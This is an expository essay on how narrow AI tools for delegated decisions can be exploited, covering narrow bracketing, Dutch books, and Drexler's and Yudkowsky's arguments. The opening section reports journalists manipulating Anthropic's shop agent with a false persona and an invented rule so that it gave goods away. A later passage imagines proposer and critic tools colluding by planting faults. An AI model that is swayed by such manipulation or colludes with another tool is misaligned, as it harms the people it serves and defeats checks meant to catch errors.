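The shop also got a supervisor, an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. But the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both cost the shop the full price of an item, while a 20% discount on a $10 product loses only $2. Like the travellers' club, refunds were another way to give customers what they wanted.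 Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of the CEO. The CEO ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so it had no independent standard for judging Claudius's decisions.

The two phases were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and improved the instructions. It also noticed that its staff were getting tired of asking for deals. It did not measure how much each of these changes contributed to the improvement.

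Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try both setups. A Hebrew version of their account, Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, reports that Claudius kept strictly to its rules while only a few employees could message it, but became less careful after almost 70 journalists joined. One journalist exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius and convinced it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it announced that everything was free. Another invented a company rule and told Claudius it was breaking it. The shop lost more than $1,000 even though it had an AI CEO. The first trick changed Claudius's goal, and the second gave it a false reason to make an exception, much like the forged letter from the traveller's employer.

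A later simulation suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports on Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, in which some suppliers try to exploit the models. Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with just over $8,000 on average across five runs, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, mainly because it trusted suppliers too much. It bought cans of soda for $2.40 each and once paid a supplier that had gone out of business. Given such differences between models, the newer models may account for much of the improvement in Anthropic's second phase.

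## Several tools at once

An agent that delegates widely will have several tools, perhaps one for travel, one for its calendar and one for insurance, each with its own fixed objective. The proof that a consistent tool stops money pumps covers each tool separately but not all of them together, because it requires the same function to govern every trade.

### Two prices for an hour

Suppose a person has a household program that pays someone to do chores whenever an hour of free time costs $50 or less. A separate work program accepts freelance jobs that pay at least $30 an hour. A neighbour hires the person for an hour through the work program, at $30, and then sells the household program an hour of chores for $50. The person has as much free time as before and $20 less. The neighbour has exchanged an hour of work for an hour of work and gained $20, and can repeat the trade as long as both programs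 keep the same rules.

Each program is consistent. The household program always values an hour at $50, and the work program always values it at $30. The neighbour profits from the difference, a practice traders call arbitrage.

With more tools, the loss is harder to spot. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky describes Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. If a different tool had made each trade, each tool's records would contain one trade at one rate, and someone checking only one tool would find no mistake.

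An outsider can exploit such differences only if it can trade with both tools and carry the same resource from one to the other, and if its costs are smaller than the gap. If finding the job and arranging the chores cost the neighbour $25 in time and fees, a gap of $20 would not be worth exploiting. One tool must also pay more for the resource than the other asks for it. If the household program paid at most $30 for an hour and the work program asked for at least $50, no neighbour could profit.

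### Two gambles that go badly together

Tools can also lose money together when they agree about every price, because they take risks separately. The standard example is an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. The economists Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated it with these two choices, and told participants that both would count:

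- A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25% chance of gaining £10.
- C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75% chance of losing £10.

Many people choose A and D. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory predicts this, because it describes people as cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid a loss. The problem appears when the results of the two choices are added together.

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
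|---|---|---|
| A and D | £2.40 gain | £7.60 loss |
| B and C | £2.50 gain | £7.50 loss |

B and C together give the same chances as A and D, with 10p more in each case. D is the same gamble as B with £10 taken off both outcomes, so each pair amounts to gamble B plus a fixed sum. The fixed sum is £2.40 − £10 = −£7.60 with A and D, and −£7.50 with B and C. Someone who picks A and D gives up 10p of expected value to avoid the risk in B, then takes on the same risk in D.

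Anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer the odds from B and C to those from A and D. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. The two gambles depend on separate draws, so a person who chose B and C could still end up with less money than one who chose A and D.

### How often people make the mistake

Rabin and Weizsäcker ran the experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. Of the 53 who made the two choices for real money, 28% chose A and D. Another 45 people chose among the four combinations with the totals already worked out, and none picked A and D. The researchers also gave a representative sample of Americans hypothetical choices with larger sums. The loss in the table is the average amount forgone by choosing the dominated combination.

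| Version | Loss | Dominated choices, decisions shown separately | Dominated choices, combinations shown together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, real money | £0.10 | 28% | 0% |
| Survey, same choices in dollars, 100 times larger | $10 | 66% | 6% |
| Survey, even-chance gambles | $75 | 40% | 3% |
| Survey, other even-chance gambles | $50 | 50% | 29% |

In the first three versions, working out the totals nearly eliminated the mistake, which is strong evidence that people had been bracketing narrowly. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for the last version, which is an anomaly. Their statistical model of the survey attributes about 89% of decisions to narrow bracketing. The model assumes that everyone has the same preferences, but a test that allows preferences to differ also supports narrow bracketing. In the two survey groups that allow the comparison, people who considered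 their decisions together could account for at most a third of the choices. Education and skill at mathematics made no significant difference to how often people chose dominated combinations.

Tools are in a worse position than the human participants, whose two decisions were on the same sheet of paper. A tool that receives only one class of choices is a narrow bracketer by design, because the scope rule sends the other choice elsewhere.

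### Why almost any attitude to risk has this problem

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that the mistake can happen whenever an agent's caution about a gamble changes with the other sums involved, even if the agent has no taste for gambling with losses.

Their proof uses two definitions. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum the agent considers exactly as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent, or how much the agent would give up on average to avoid the risk. Here π(*L*) is the premium on a gamble *L*, and *L* + *d* is the same gamble with a fixed sum *d* added to every outcome. They prove (Proposition 1) that if π(*L*) and π(*L* + *d*) differ by more than some amount δ, there is a pair of independent choices in which a narrow bracketer picks a combination worse than another by δ.

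To construct the pair, suppose that *L* + *d* has the larger premium, and let ε be a tiny sum. The agent faces two choices:

- the gamble *L* + *d*, or its certainty equivalent plus ε;
- the gamble *L*, or its certainty equivalent minus ε.

A narrow bracketer takes the sure sum in one case and keeps the gamble *L* in the other. With the choices reversed, it would still hold one copy of the gamble, but its fixed sum would be larger by

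π(*L* + *d*) − π(*L*) − 2ε

which is more than δ if ε is small enough. The agent has paid to avoid the risk where it charges itself most for doing so, and has kept the risk where avoiding it was cheap.

Two copies of the same tool can make this mistake. Suppose each copy manages one account and maximizes the expected square root of the money in it. The small account has an even chance of ending with $0 or $100. The average of the square roots is 5, so the certainty equivalent is 5² = $25, and the premium is $25. The large account has an even chance of ending with $300 or $400, so its certainty equivalent is about $348.20 and its premium is about $1.80.

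An outsider offers to replace the small account's gamble with $26 and the large account's gamble with $348. The small account's tool accepts and the large account's tool refuses, which leaves the agent with a total of $326 or $426. If each tool had done the opposite, the total would have been $348 or $448, with the same odds. The agent ends up $22 worse off even though both tools have the same objective, because each applies it to only part of the money.

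The proposition assumes only that the agent can rank all gambles, prefers more money to less, and has a certainty equivalent for each gamble. If the agent also maximizes expected utility, the possible loss depends on how much its caution varies. For the average preferences in their survey, Rabin and Weizsäcker calculate that one pair of choices could cost a person about $183, with outcomes between a loss of $1,550 and a gain of $2,500. They also show that an agent that mostly considers the total, but gives even a very small weight to each decision's separate result, can still make a dominated pair of choices, unless it belongs to the exception below.

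### The exception, and its limits

Among agents that maximize expected utility, the exception is constant absolute risk aversion. An agent of this kind has the utility function

*U*(*x*) = −e^(−*rx*)

for some fixed positive number *r*, where a larger *r* means more caution. If every outcome of a gamble rises by $100, every utility is multiplied by the same number, so the agent's premium for the gamble stays the same. When two gambles are independent, the certainty equivalent of the pair is also the sum of the two separate ones. Choosing the best option in each decision therefore gives the best combination, and the agent never makes a dominated pair of choices.

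*Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) derives the same family of functions by assuming that an agent maximizes expected utility over wealth and that its valuations of separate gambles always add up. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) drops the assumption of expected utility and finds a somewhat larger class, in which an agent values a gamble at a weighted average of its certainty equivalents under different values of *r*. The paper proves that an agent with any other preferences risks a dominated total when it makes its choices over independent gambles separately.

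Rabin and Weizsäcker observe that economists generally agree constant absolute risk aversion is not the best description of people. That matters less for a tool, since its designer can choose the function. But all the tools need the same *r*. Suppose an agent's car and boat each carry an independent, even chance of gaining or losing $100. The car tool has an *r* of 0.004 and would pay up to about $19.50 to avoid the gamble. The boat tool has an *r* of 0.001 and would pay up to about $5. An insurer offers to take the car gamble for $15 and the boat gamble for $10. The car tool accepts and the boat tool declines, so the agent pays $15 and keeps one gamble. Insuring the boat instead of the car would have left the agent with an identical gamble for $5 less.

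An outsider can also profit without any risk, which is better for it than selling insurance at a poor price. It charges $15 to take the car gamble, then pays the boat tool $6 to take on that gamble in addition to its own. The boat tool accepts because it requires only $5. The agent now has the same two gambles it started with and $9 less, and the outsider has gained $9. This works because the tools put different prices on the same gamble, as in the example with two prices for an hour.

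Even a common *r* doesn't protect the agent from exploitation when gambles are correlated. Suppose the agent's savings tool holds a contract that gains $100 if the dollar rises and loses $100 if it falls. Its business tool holds the opposite contract, so the agent has no overall risk. If each tool would pay $15 to get rid of its contract, a dealer can collect $30 for taking both. The contracts cancel out for the dealer too, so the dealer keeps the $30 whatever the dollar does. If the tools were risk-seeking, the dealer could sell each of them one side of the same coin toss at a price above its expected value.

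Risk neutrality, the limiting case in which *r* is zero, prevents this. Risk-neutral tools value each gamble at its expected value, and the expected value of a combination of gambles is the sum of their expected values, even when the gambles are correlated. The opposite contracts each have an expected value of zero, so neither tool pays to get rid of its own. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) proves that expected value is the only way of valuing gambles that never gives a better gamble a lower value and whose values add up for all pairs, including correlated ones.

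The result goes back to Bruno de Finetti's work on Dutch books. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, restate that work as a condition on one person's preferences, without a bookmaker as a player in a game. Rabin and Weizsäcker build on their version to show that any narrow bracketer who is not risk-neutral will make a dominated combination of choices in some series of correlated gambles.

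Risk-neutral tools must also use the same probabilities. Suppose one tool assigns rain a probability of 0.6 and another assigns it 0.4. A bookmaker sells the first tool a ticket for 59 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and sells the second a ticket for 59 cents that pays $1 if it stays dry. Each purchase has an expected gain of one cent under the buying tool's probabilities. But together the agent has paid $1.18 for a guaranteed $1, even though each tool's own probabilities add up to one.

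### Common prices

The remedy for the two prices is to give both programs the same one. Suppose each values an hour at $40. The household program then refuses to pay the neighbour $50 for chores, and the work program refuses to work for $30. More generally, let *p* be the common price of an hour, *m* the person's money and *h* their free hours, and define

*V* = *m* + *p* × *h*

If every tool buys hours only for *p* or less and sells them only for *p* or more, no trade by any tool lowers *V*. The trades then fit into one chain again, and no series of them can leave the person with the same number of hours but less money. Any fixed *p* gives this protection, as any fixed ranking of cities did for the traveller.

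The same reasoning applies to every resource that passes between tools, including risk. For example, if all the tools put the same price on a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, the bookmaker gains nothing by selling that ticket to one tool and the opposite ticket to another. To price gambles the same way, the tools need the same probabilities and the same attitude to risk.

Tools that handle small sums can be risk-neutral at little cost. Suppose an agent with constant absolute risk aversion would pay about $500 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing $10,000. It would pay only about 5 cents to avoid the same gamble for $100. Making its everyday tools risk-neutral would therefore change little, provided they don't all bet on the same event, since a hundred $100 bets on one event amount to a single $10,000 bet. Decisions about large risks, such as insuring a house, could go to a single tool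 that keeps track of them all.

The tools can stop outsiders without sharing a common price, as long as the most that any tool will pay is no higher than the least that any tool will accept. A household program that pays at most $30 for an hour and a work program that asks for at least $50 meet this condition.

But this pair can still waste money. Suppose an hour of cleaning costs $35 and a freelance job pays $45 an hour. The person could do the job, pay for the cleaning, and have $10 more with no loss of free time. The household program rejects the cleaning because $35 is too much, and the work program rejects the job because $45 is too little. Rejecting both is a dominated choice, though no one gains from it. If the programs used the same price for an hour of the person's time, they could not make this mistake, because that price would have to be both below $35 to reject the cleaning and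 above $45 to reject the job.

Exploitation requires another party who collects what the agent loses, so the person was exploited in the case of the neighbour but only wasteful in the case of the cleaner. An agent has to close the gap between its tools' prices if it wants to lose nothing, but it can leave a gap if it cares only about keeping outsiders from profiting.

### What full efficiency requires

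Closing every such gap brings back a good deal of global coherence. Suppose several tools share a stock of money, hours and other resources, and tool *i* gives a score *U*ᵢ to the share it receives. A division of the resources is efficient if no other division raises one tool's score without lowering another's. Suppose also that the scores are concave, which means that a blend of two shares always scores at least as much as the same blend of their scores. Extra resources then bring diminishing or constant returns. Under that condition, every efficient division maximizes a weighted sum

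*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + ... + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

for some set of weights, none of them negative and at least one positive.

With two tools, a graph shows why. The horizontal axis is one tool's score and the vertical axis is the other's. A shaded region covers every pair of scores that some division can achieve, along with every pair that is worse for both tools. By concavity, averaging any two divisions gives each tool at least the average of its two scores, so the region has no dents. An efficient pair lies on the region's outer edge, so a straight line can touch the edge there without cutting through the region. The slope of that line gives the two weights. Every other achievable pair lies on or below the line, so none has a higher weighted sum.

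Maximizing the weighted sum also makes every tool that uses both hours and dollars trade them at the same rate. If one tool could gain more weighted score from an extra hour than another would lose by giving it up, moving the hour would raise the sum. So at the maximum, an extra hour adds the same weighted score for every tool that uses hours, and the same is true of an extra dollar.

The weights have to stay the same from one decision to the next. Suppose an agent divides $100 a month between health and travel, and each tool's score is the square root of the amount it spends. In January the agent weights health and travel 4 to 3, so health gets $64 and travel gets $36. In February it reverses the weights and the amounts. Each month's division is efficient by itself, and over the two months each tool scores 8 + 6 = 14. An equal split in both months would have given each tool about 14.14.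 Changing the weights therefore lowered both tools' totals, even though no outsider was involved.

A weighted sum with fixed weights is one utility function, so tools that waste nothing behave, in everything they share, like parts of a single maximizer. Nobody has to choose the weights, which can result from how the tools happen to divide the money. But the weights still set rates of exchange between things the agent may never have compared. If the last $20 spent on hotels buys a quiet night and the last $20 spent on chores buys half an hour, the tools are treating a quiet night and half an hour as equally valuable.

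This weakens one of the attractions of narrow tools. Tan and colleagues expect that people can weigh their values within a task but often not across tasks, and full efficiency requires weights across tasks. Keeping outsiders from profiting is less demanding, because the tools need to agree only on the relative values of resources that can pass between them. Hours and dollars can, but a quiet night usually can't, so the hotel tool can put any value on quiet without creating a difference that outsiders could exploit. Neither requirement affects preferences that no tool handles.

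Without concavity, an efficient choice need not maximize any weighted sum of the tools' scores. Suppose an indivisible resource can be allocated between two tools in only three ways, with scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The last allocation is efficient, since any change makes one of the tools worse off. But no weights select it, because one of the other two always has a higher weighted sum. If expected scores are what matter, the agent could toss a coin between the first two allocations, which gives each tool an expected score of 5 and maximizes an equally weighted sum. An agent that won't toss the coin can choose (4, 4) without wasting anything in the ordinary sense.

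### Drexler's services and the hospital budget

Two well-known arguments about AI seem to conflict on whether a collection of consistent parts must act like one maximizer. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services that each perform bounded tasks, such as translation or design, and he rejects the assumption that such a system would amount to a single agent with a single utility function.

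He grants that each service may satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which he says can be very easy. A system that does nothing satisfies them, as does one that acts only once, since it has no second choice to contradict the first. A translation program that always turns the same text into the same output can contain any amount of knowledge and still never violate them. But there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents into one. Game theory also shows that rational agents may fail to reach an efficient outcome, because each may do what is best for itself even when another combination of choices would suit them all better.

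Drexler considers some of this conflict useful. One service might propose plans while another looks for faults in them, and the client benefits because the two services do not cooperate. He adds that someone dealing with a group of services can consult one without the others, which is impossible with a single agent.

Yudkowsky's argument uses a hospital administrator named Robert from a psychology experiment in 2000. Most subjects were angry that Robert would even consider whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a list of options. The transplant would save one life, a $100,000 dialysis machine would save three, and spending $10,000 to train nurses to insert tubes hygienically would save a hundred.

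Suppose Robert cares only about saving as many lives as possible, not about money. If he spends $1 million on the liver instead of ten dialysis machines, he saves one person with money that could have saved 30. To save as many lives as he can with his money, he must accept the options that cost less than some amount per life and reject those that cost more. His choices will then look as though he had put a price on a life, though he may never have thought of one. That price measures what else the same money could have done.

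Yudkowsky notes some exceptions. An option that saves 100,000 people for $200 million is excellent value but beyond Robert's budget, and near the end of the budget he may have to take a smaller project because the better one no longer fits. A range of prices may also match his choices. If Robert values some lives more than others, the argument still applies, but to the rates at which he trades lives in one group for lives in another. If no consistent rates fit his choices, he could rearrange the money to save more people in one group without losing any in another.

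If Robert hands the budget to two tools, one for transplants and one for equipment, each can use a consistent price per life and the hospital can still save fewer lives than its budget allows. The transplant tool might pay up to $1 million per life while the equipment tool rejects anything above $30,000. This is the kind of system Drexler describes, and it shows that consistent parts don't always make a consistent whole. It doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who concludes only that if Robert saves as many lives as his money allows, his choices fit one price.

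The two arguments are therefore compatible. Drexler is right that the services can each be rational without reaching a common price, and Yudkowsky is right that they would reach one if all the waste were removed. Drexler himself says that their joint outcome may be inefficient. The two writers disagree about how much waste would remain in practice, which neither argument settles.

Drexler's example of the critic also shows that the tools' own scores can be the wrong measure of waste. If a proposer scores points for plans that pass and a critic scores points for faults found, both could do well by agreeing that the proposer will plant small faults for the critic to report. This would be efficient by the tools' scores but useless to their client. Robert's case avoids this problem because both of his tools are supposed to save lives, so anyone can compare how many lives they save per dollar.

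### Waste in American safety spending

Researchers have tried to measure this kind of waste in a real system with many separate decision-makers. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and her colleagues at Harvard, collected cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States, from vaccinations to limits on benzene. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved.

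| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All | $42,000 |

These medians don't directly show how much moving money would help, because that depends on what an extra dollar would achieve in each place. In a follow-up study, Tengs and the policy analyst John Graham estimated the gain from reallocating money among 185 measures with national figures. According to Tengs's summary for the NCPA, an American think tank, the measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000, about twice as many.

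One of her examples involves only two programmes. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, and screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236. Moving $45,000 a year from the emissions rule to screening would have reached the 20% of black newborns whom the programme missed, and added a total of 192 years to their lives. At the stated rate, the plants' neighbours and workers would have lost about three days of life in total.

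No one exploited the difference for profit. A trader can buy an hour from one program and sell it to another, but can't buy years of life from a hospital and sell them to an environmental regulator. The people who could have lived longer bore the loss.

The size of the loss is disputed. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put into effect only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study. Yet Tengs had told the Senate that the study treated only 20 of its 185 measures as entirely unused. The study must therefore have counted as partly in use at least 59 environmental measures that the agency had never implemented. If nobody was spending money on those measures, there was none to move elsewhere. Tengs replied that, according to experts she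 consulted, some of these controls might be in use even though no rule required them. Heinzerling, a law professor, thought it unlikely that firms would voluntarily pay for such expensive measures.

This objection weakens the national total more than it weakens a comparison between two programmes that were actually in operation. Tengs lists the phosphorus rule as fully in force, and it cost more than 20,000 times as much per year of life as the screening.

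Heinzerling also objects that the studies count only deaths. An environmental rule may also prevent nonfatal illness or protect a river, and counting years of life gives more weight to saving the young than the old. Tengs acknowledges that her method leaves out other benefits. If the regulator's spending also made rivers cleaner, part of its higher cost per year of life paid for something the hospital didn't provide, and moving the money would have sacrificed a benefit that isn't included in the totals.

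## How far delegation would spread

An agent whose booking program saves it money might then delegate its insurance, shopping and eventually most of its decisions. If every extension saved more than it cost, the agent could end up nearly as consistent as if it had reformed all its preferences. Whether an extension saves money depends on how often other parties exploit the decisions it would cover, and on what the tool costs.

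### When a tool pays for itself

For one class of decisions over a year, let *N* be the number of offers, *e* the share that exploit the agent's inconsistency, *L* the average loss from accepting one of those, *k* the share of them that the tool catches, and *C* the cost of the tool. The tool pays for itself when

*N* × *e* × *L* × *k* > *C*

The drawbacks of delegating include the resources needed to build and run the tool. The agent also loses out when the tool's objective differs from what the agent cares about, as when the booking program blocks a trip to a friend's wedding.

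Suppose the traveller gets 1,000 ticket offers a year, an exploitative offer would cost it $50, the program catches 90% of exploitative offers, and *C* is $600. If 2% of offers are exploitative, the program is worth having because it saves 1,000 × 0.02 × 50 × 0.9 = $900, but at 0.5% it saves only $225. It breaks even when 600/45,000, or about 1.3%, of offers are exploitative.

More offers don't always make the program worthwhile. Suppose the program costs $200 to build and the other $400 is running cost and misfit, at 40 cents an offer. At 2%, the program saves 90 cents an offer, or 50 cents after those costs, so it recovers the building cost after 400 offers. At 0.5%, it saves only 22.5 cents an offer, so it loses money on every one.

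The traveller could apply the same test to other parts of its life, perhaps with these results:

| Decisions | Offers a year | Exploitative | Loss from each | Caught | Saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 1,000 | 2% | $50 | 90% | $900 | $600 |
| Insurance | 20 | 10% | $500 | 80% | $800 | $300 |
| Restaurant meals | 300 | 1% | $10 | 90% | $27 | $150 |
| Favours for friends | 100 | 2% | $100 | 50% | $100 | $2,000 |

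This traveller would delegate only tickets and insurance. Meals involve too little money to be worth delegating, and a program that decided which friends to help would often get it wrong.

In practice the agent has to guess *e*. Even if 2% of offers are exploitative, there is a 13% chance that 100 offers include none. The agent may also fail to recognize exploitation, because each trade in a money pump looks like an improvement.

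### Why the saving may be small

Bales gives several reasons to expect that protection against exploitation would save little. An agent loses nothing from an exploitable preference until someone exploits it, and that person must know about the preference, want to take advantage of it, and have the means. For example, if an AI system has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them.

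Consistency also protects an agent against only one kind of exploitation. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more about the stock market, and employers and states can use economic or military power. An agent that maximizes expected utility is vulnerable to all of these, and Bales points out that a determined exploiter can switch methods. Suppose the booking program blocks 18 of the 20 exploitative offers in a year, but nine of the traders return, lie about a ticket and take $50 each. The program's saving falls from $900 to $450, which no longer covers its cost.

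Some successful institutions have exploitable preferences. Bales imagines a company board on which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member may be consistent, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards still decide this way despite strong commercial pressure to make good decisions. Bales infers that the exploitability does little harm in practice, or that the benefits of majority voting outweigh the harm. The same goes for democracies, where successive governments can reverse one another's preferences.

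This is weak evidence that exploitable preferences are harmless everywhere. Nobody can lead a board around the cycle if it votes once on X, Y and Z and then moves on, but someone could lead the traveller around it, because the traveller gets a new offer every day.

### Competition as a substitute

A market can protect an inconsistent agent without any tool. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who thinks eating an apple will save their life, and so values one at $10 million. The mistake costs them nothing if many sellers compete, because they pay the same price as everyone else. It could ruin them if they thought only one farm's apples would work and the farmer knew they thought so.

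Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general result of this kind for a competitive economy that runs over several periods. Consumers may have any time-separable preferences (roughly, utility is a sum of separate amounts for each period) and any beliefs about their own future behavior. In equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, although a monopolist could exploit the same consumers.

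Laibson's example is a consumer named Naif who has 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. Naif's utility on day 1 is

ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃)

and on day 2 it is

ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃

Each day, Naif gives the present twice the weight of any later day. But on day 1, Naif wrongly expects to weigh days 2 and 3 equally when day 2 comes. The table shows planned consumption on the three days.

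| | With a single trader | With competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader offers Naif a plan that is just good enough to accept, and keeps what is left over. On day 2 Naif's preferences have changed, so the trader does it again. Naif ends up with less on every day, and the trader gains about a third of a unit. If traders compete, they have to offer better terms, until a unit on one day trades for exactly a unit on another. Naif still makes a trade on day 1 and reverses it on day 2, but loses nothing.

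Naif could also escape the single trader by predicting its own behaviour correctly. In Laibson's model, a consumer who knows on day 1 what it will want on day 2 keeps its original 3, 2 and 1, even against a monopolist. An agent that understands its own inconsistency therefore has less need for such a tool.

The theorem does not cover the traveller, whose preferences are cyclic at a single moment. Competition would still help by pushing fares down to the carriers' costs. If a trip costs a carrier $5, the traveller would lose $15 a lap instead of $60, and no carrier would profit from the traveller's cyclic preferences. Trading costs matter for Naif too. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that costly trading makes Dutch books plausible, but only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour.

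### What competition leaves unprotected

Consumers can lose in a competitive market even if nobody exploits them. Laibson considers a consumer with Naif's preferences who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days and, after trading at fair prices, has 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so no trader has gained. But by the utility formulas above, the consumer is worse off by their preferences on each of the three days. Predicting their own behavior correctly doesn't prevent this, because on day 1 the consumer can't stop their day 2 self from taking from day 3. Laibson says a binding contract could help, but it would have to allow for unexpected events and survive attempts by third parties to undo it.

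*How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* argues that competitive markets give people the greatest opportunity to get what they want, through voluntary exchanges between a person's present and future selves. By that standard, a market succeeds if it offers every fair trade, even if consumers regret the results.

Competition can also make the losses larger. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, describe a borrower who takes a loan *c* and makes two repayments, *q* and then *r*. On signing, the borrower values the contract at

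*c* − *k*(*q*) − *k*(*r*)

where *k* measures the burden of a repayment. When the first repayment falls due, the borrower gives the burden of the second only a fraction β of its full weight. The interest rate is zero, and lenders compete until they make no profit.

With *k*(*x*) = *x*²/2 and β = ½, a borrower who foresees the change in its preferences gets a loan of 2 and makes two repayments of 1. Judged by its preferences at signing, this contract is worth 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. A borrower who underestimates the change gets a loan of 3 with two repayment options. It expects to repay about 1.73 in the first period and nothing later, which would make the contract worth about 1.5. When the time comes, it instead chooses to repay 1 and then 2, so the contract is worth only 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5.

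In this model, even the slightest underestimate has this effect, because the lender offers an attractive option that the borrower expects to use and another that the borrower ends up using. Lenders make no profit, so nobody gains what the borrower loses. Heidhues and colleagues then show how hidden fees can let firms profit as well.

Suppose a bank account costs $60 to provide and carries $100 in fees that some customers don't foresee. Others can avoid the fees with $20 worth of effort. If no customer foresees the fees, competition should push banks to pay each new customer $40. But people who don't want an account would then open one for the money and avoid the fees. Banks therefore can't offer more than $20, and they keep a profit of $20 per customer.

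If only half the customers miss the fees, the opening price falls to $10. Those customers pay $110 in total, while careful ones pay $30, including the effort of avoiding the fees. Suppose a rival explains the fees and offers an account for $60 with no other fees. Customers who understand the explanation will stay with their bank, because they pay only $30 there. The rival has made them less profitable without winning their business, which Laibson calls the "curse of education". In this example, informed customers would switch only if fewer than a fifth of the bank's customers missed the fees.

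Laibson cites an experiment in which Brown, Hossain and Morgan ran 76 iPod auctions. They estimated that raising the shipping fee by $1 increased the seller's revenue by $1.13 when the fee was hidden and by 66 cents when the listing showed it at the top. Bidders evidently did not fully allow for a fee they hadn't noticed.

More sellers may not solve the problem either. Laibson describes a model in which buyers misjudge each product's value by a random amount. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the markup with 1,000 sellers is still about half what it is with ten. Delegation therefore helps most where the agent faces a single seller, hidden charges or products that are hard to compare. To protect against hidden charges, the tool has to find the fees as well as choose consistently.

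### Why one tool can't weigh everything together

The effort and computation a tool requires can rise steeply as its scope grows. Bales observes that the effort of making an AI system consistent could instead go into improving its understanding of finance, which would protect it from better-informed investors. Maximizing expected utility over a detailed description of the world also takes too long, and a coarser description ignores distinctions that may matter to the agent.

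*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) shows how restrictive the limits on computation are. In the model, an agent faces many choices, can make each one independently of the others, and cares about the whole list of outcomes *x*₁, ..., *x*ₙ. The choices are tractable if a computer can make them in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Camara assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that no method this fast exists for a large family of difficult problems.

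For an agent that doesn't care which choice produced which outcome, such as an investor who treats income from all assets alike, Camara proves that maximizing expected utility is tractable only if the utility function is a sum of separate parts:

*u*(*x*₁, ..., *x*ₙ) = *u*₁(*x*₁) + ... + *u*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

An agent with this utility function can consider each choice alone and lose nothing, but most agents do not have it. An investor who cares only about total income must be risk-neutral to meet the condition. An investor with constant absolute risk aversion does not meet it. Such an investor can let separate tools handle independent gambles, but can lose by doing so when the gambles are correlated.

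The difficulty arises when choices depend on one another. Suppose a household must choose between two insurance policies for each of 30 possessions, and each policy pays out in certain kinds of emergency. If the household wants the highest expected total payment, it can choose for each possession separately and evaluate only 60 policies. But if it wants to be sure of at least one payment whatever the emergency, the right policy for the car depends on all the others, and there are more than a billion combinations. This is a version of the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

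When outcomes are not interchangeable, the agent can allow for some connections between its choices. Camara's example is a consumer choosing where to live and which sunscreen and winter coat to buy. The choices of sunscreen and coat both depend on the location but have little effect on each other. The consumer can therefore choose the two items separately for each location, then compare the locations. With ten locations, five sunscreens and five coats, this takes 100 evaluations of single purchases, compared with 250 evaluations to check every complete combination. Camara calls the method dynamic choice bracketing. Under a stronger conjecture about computation, Camara proves that expected-utility maximization is tractable only if connections between choices are sparse enough for a method like this to work.

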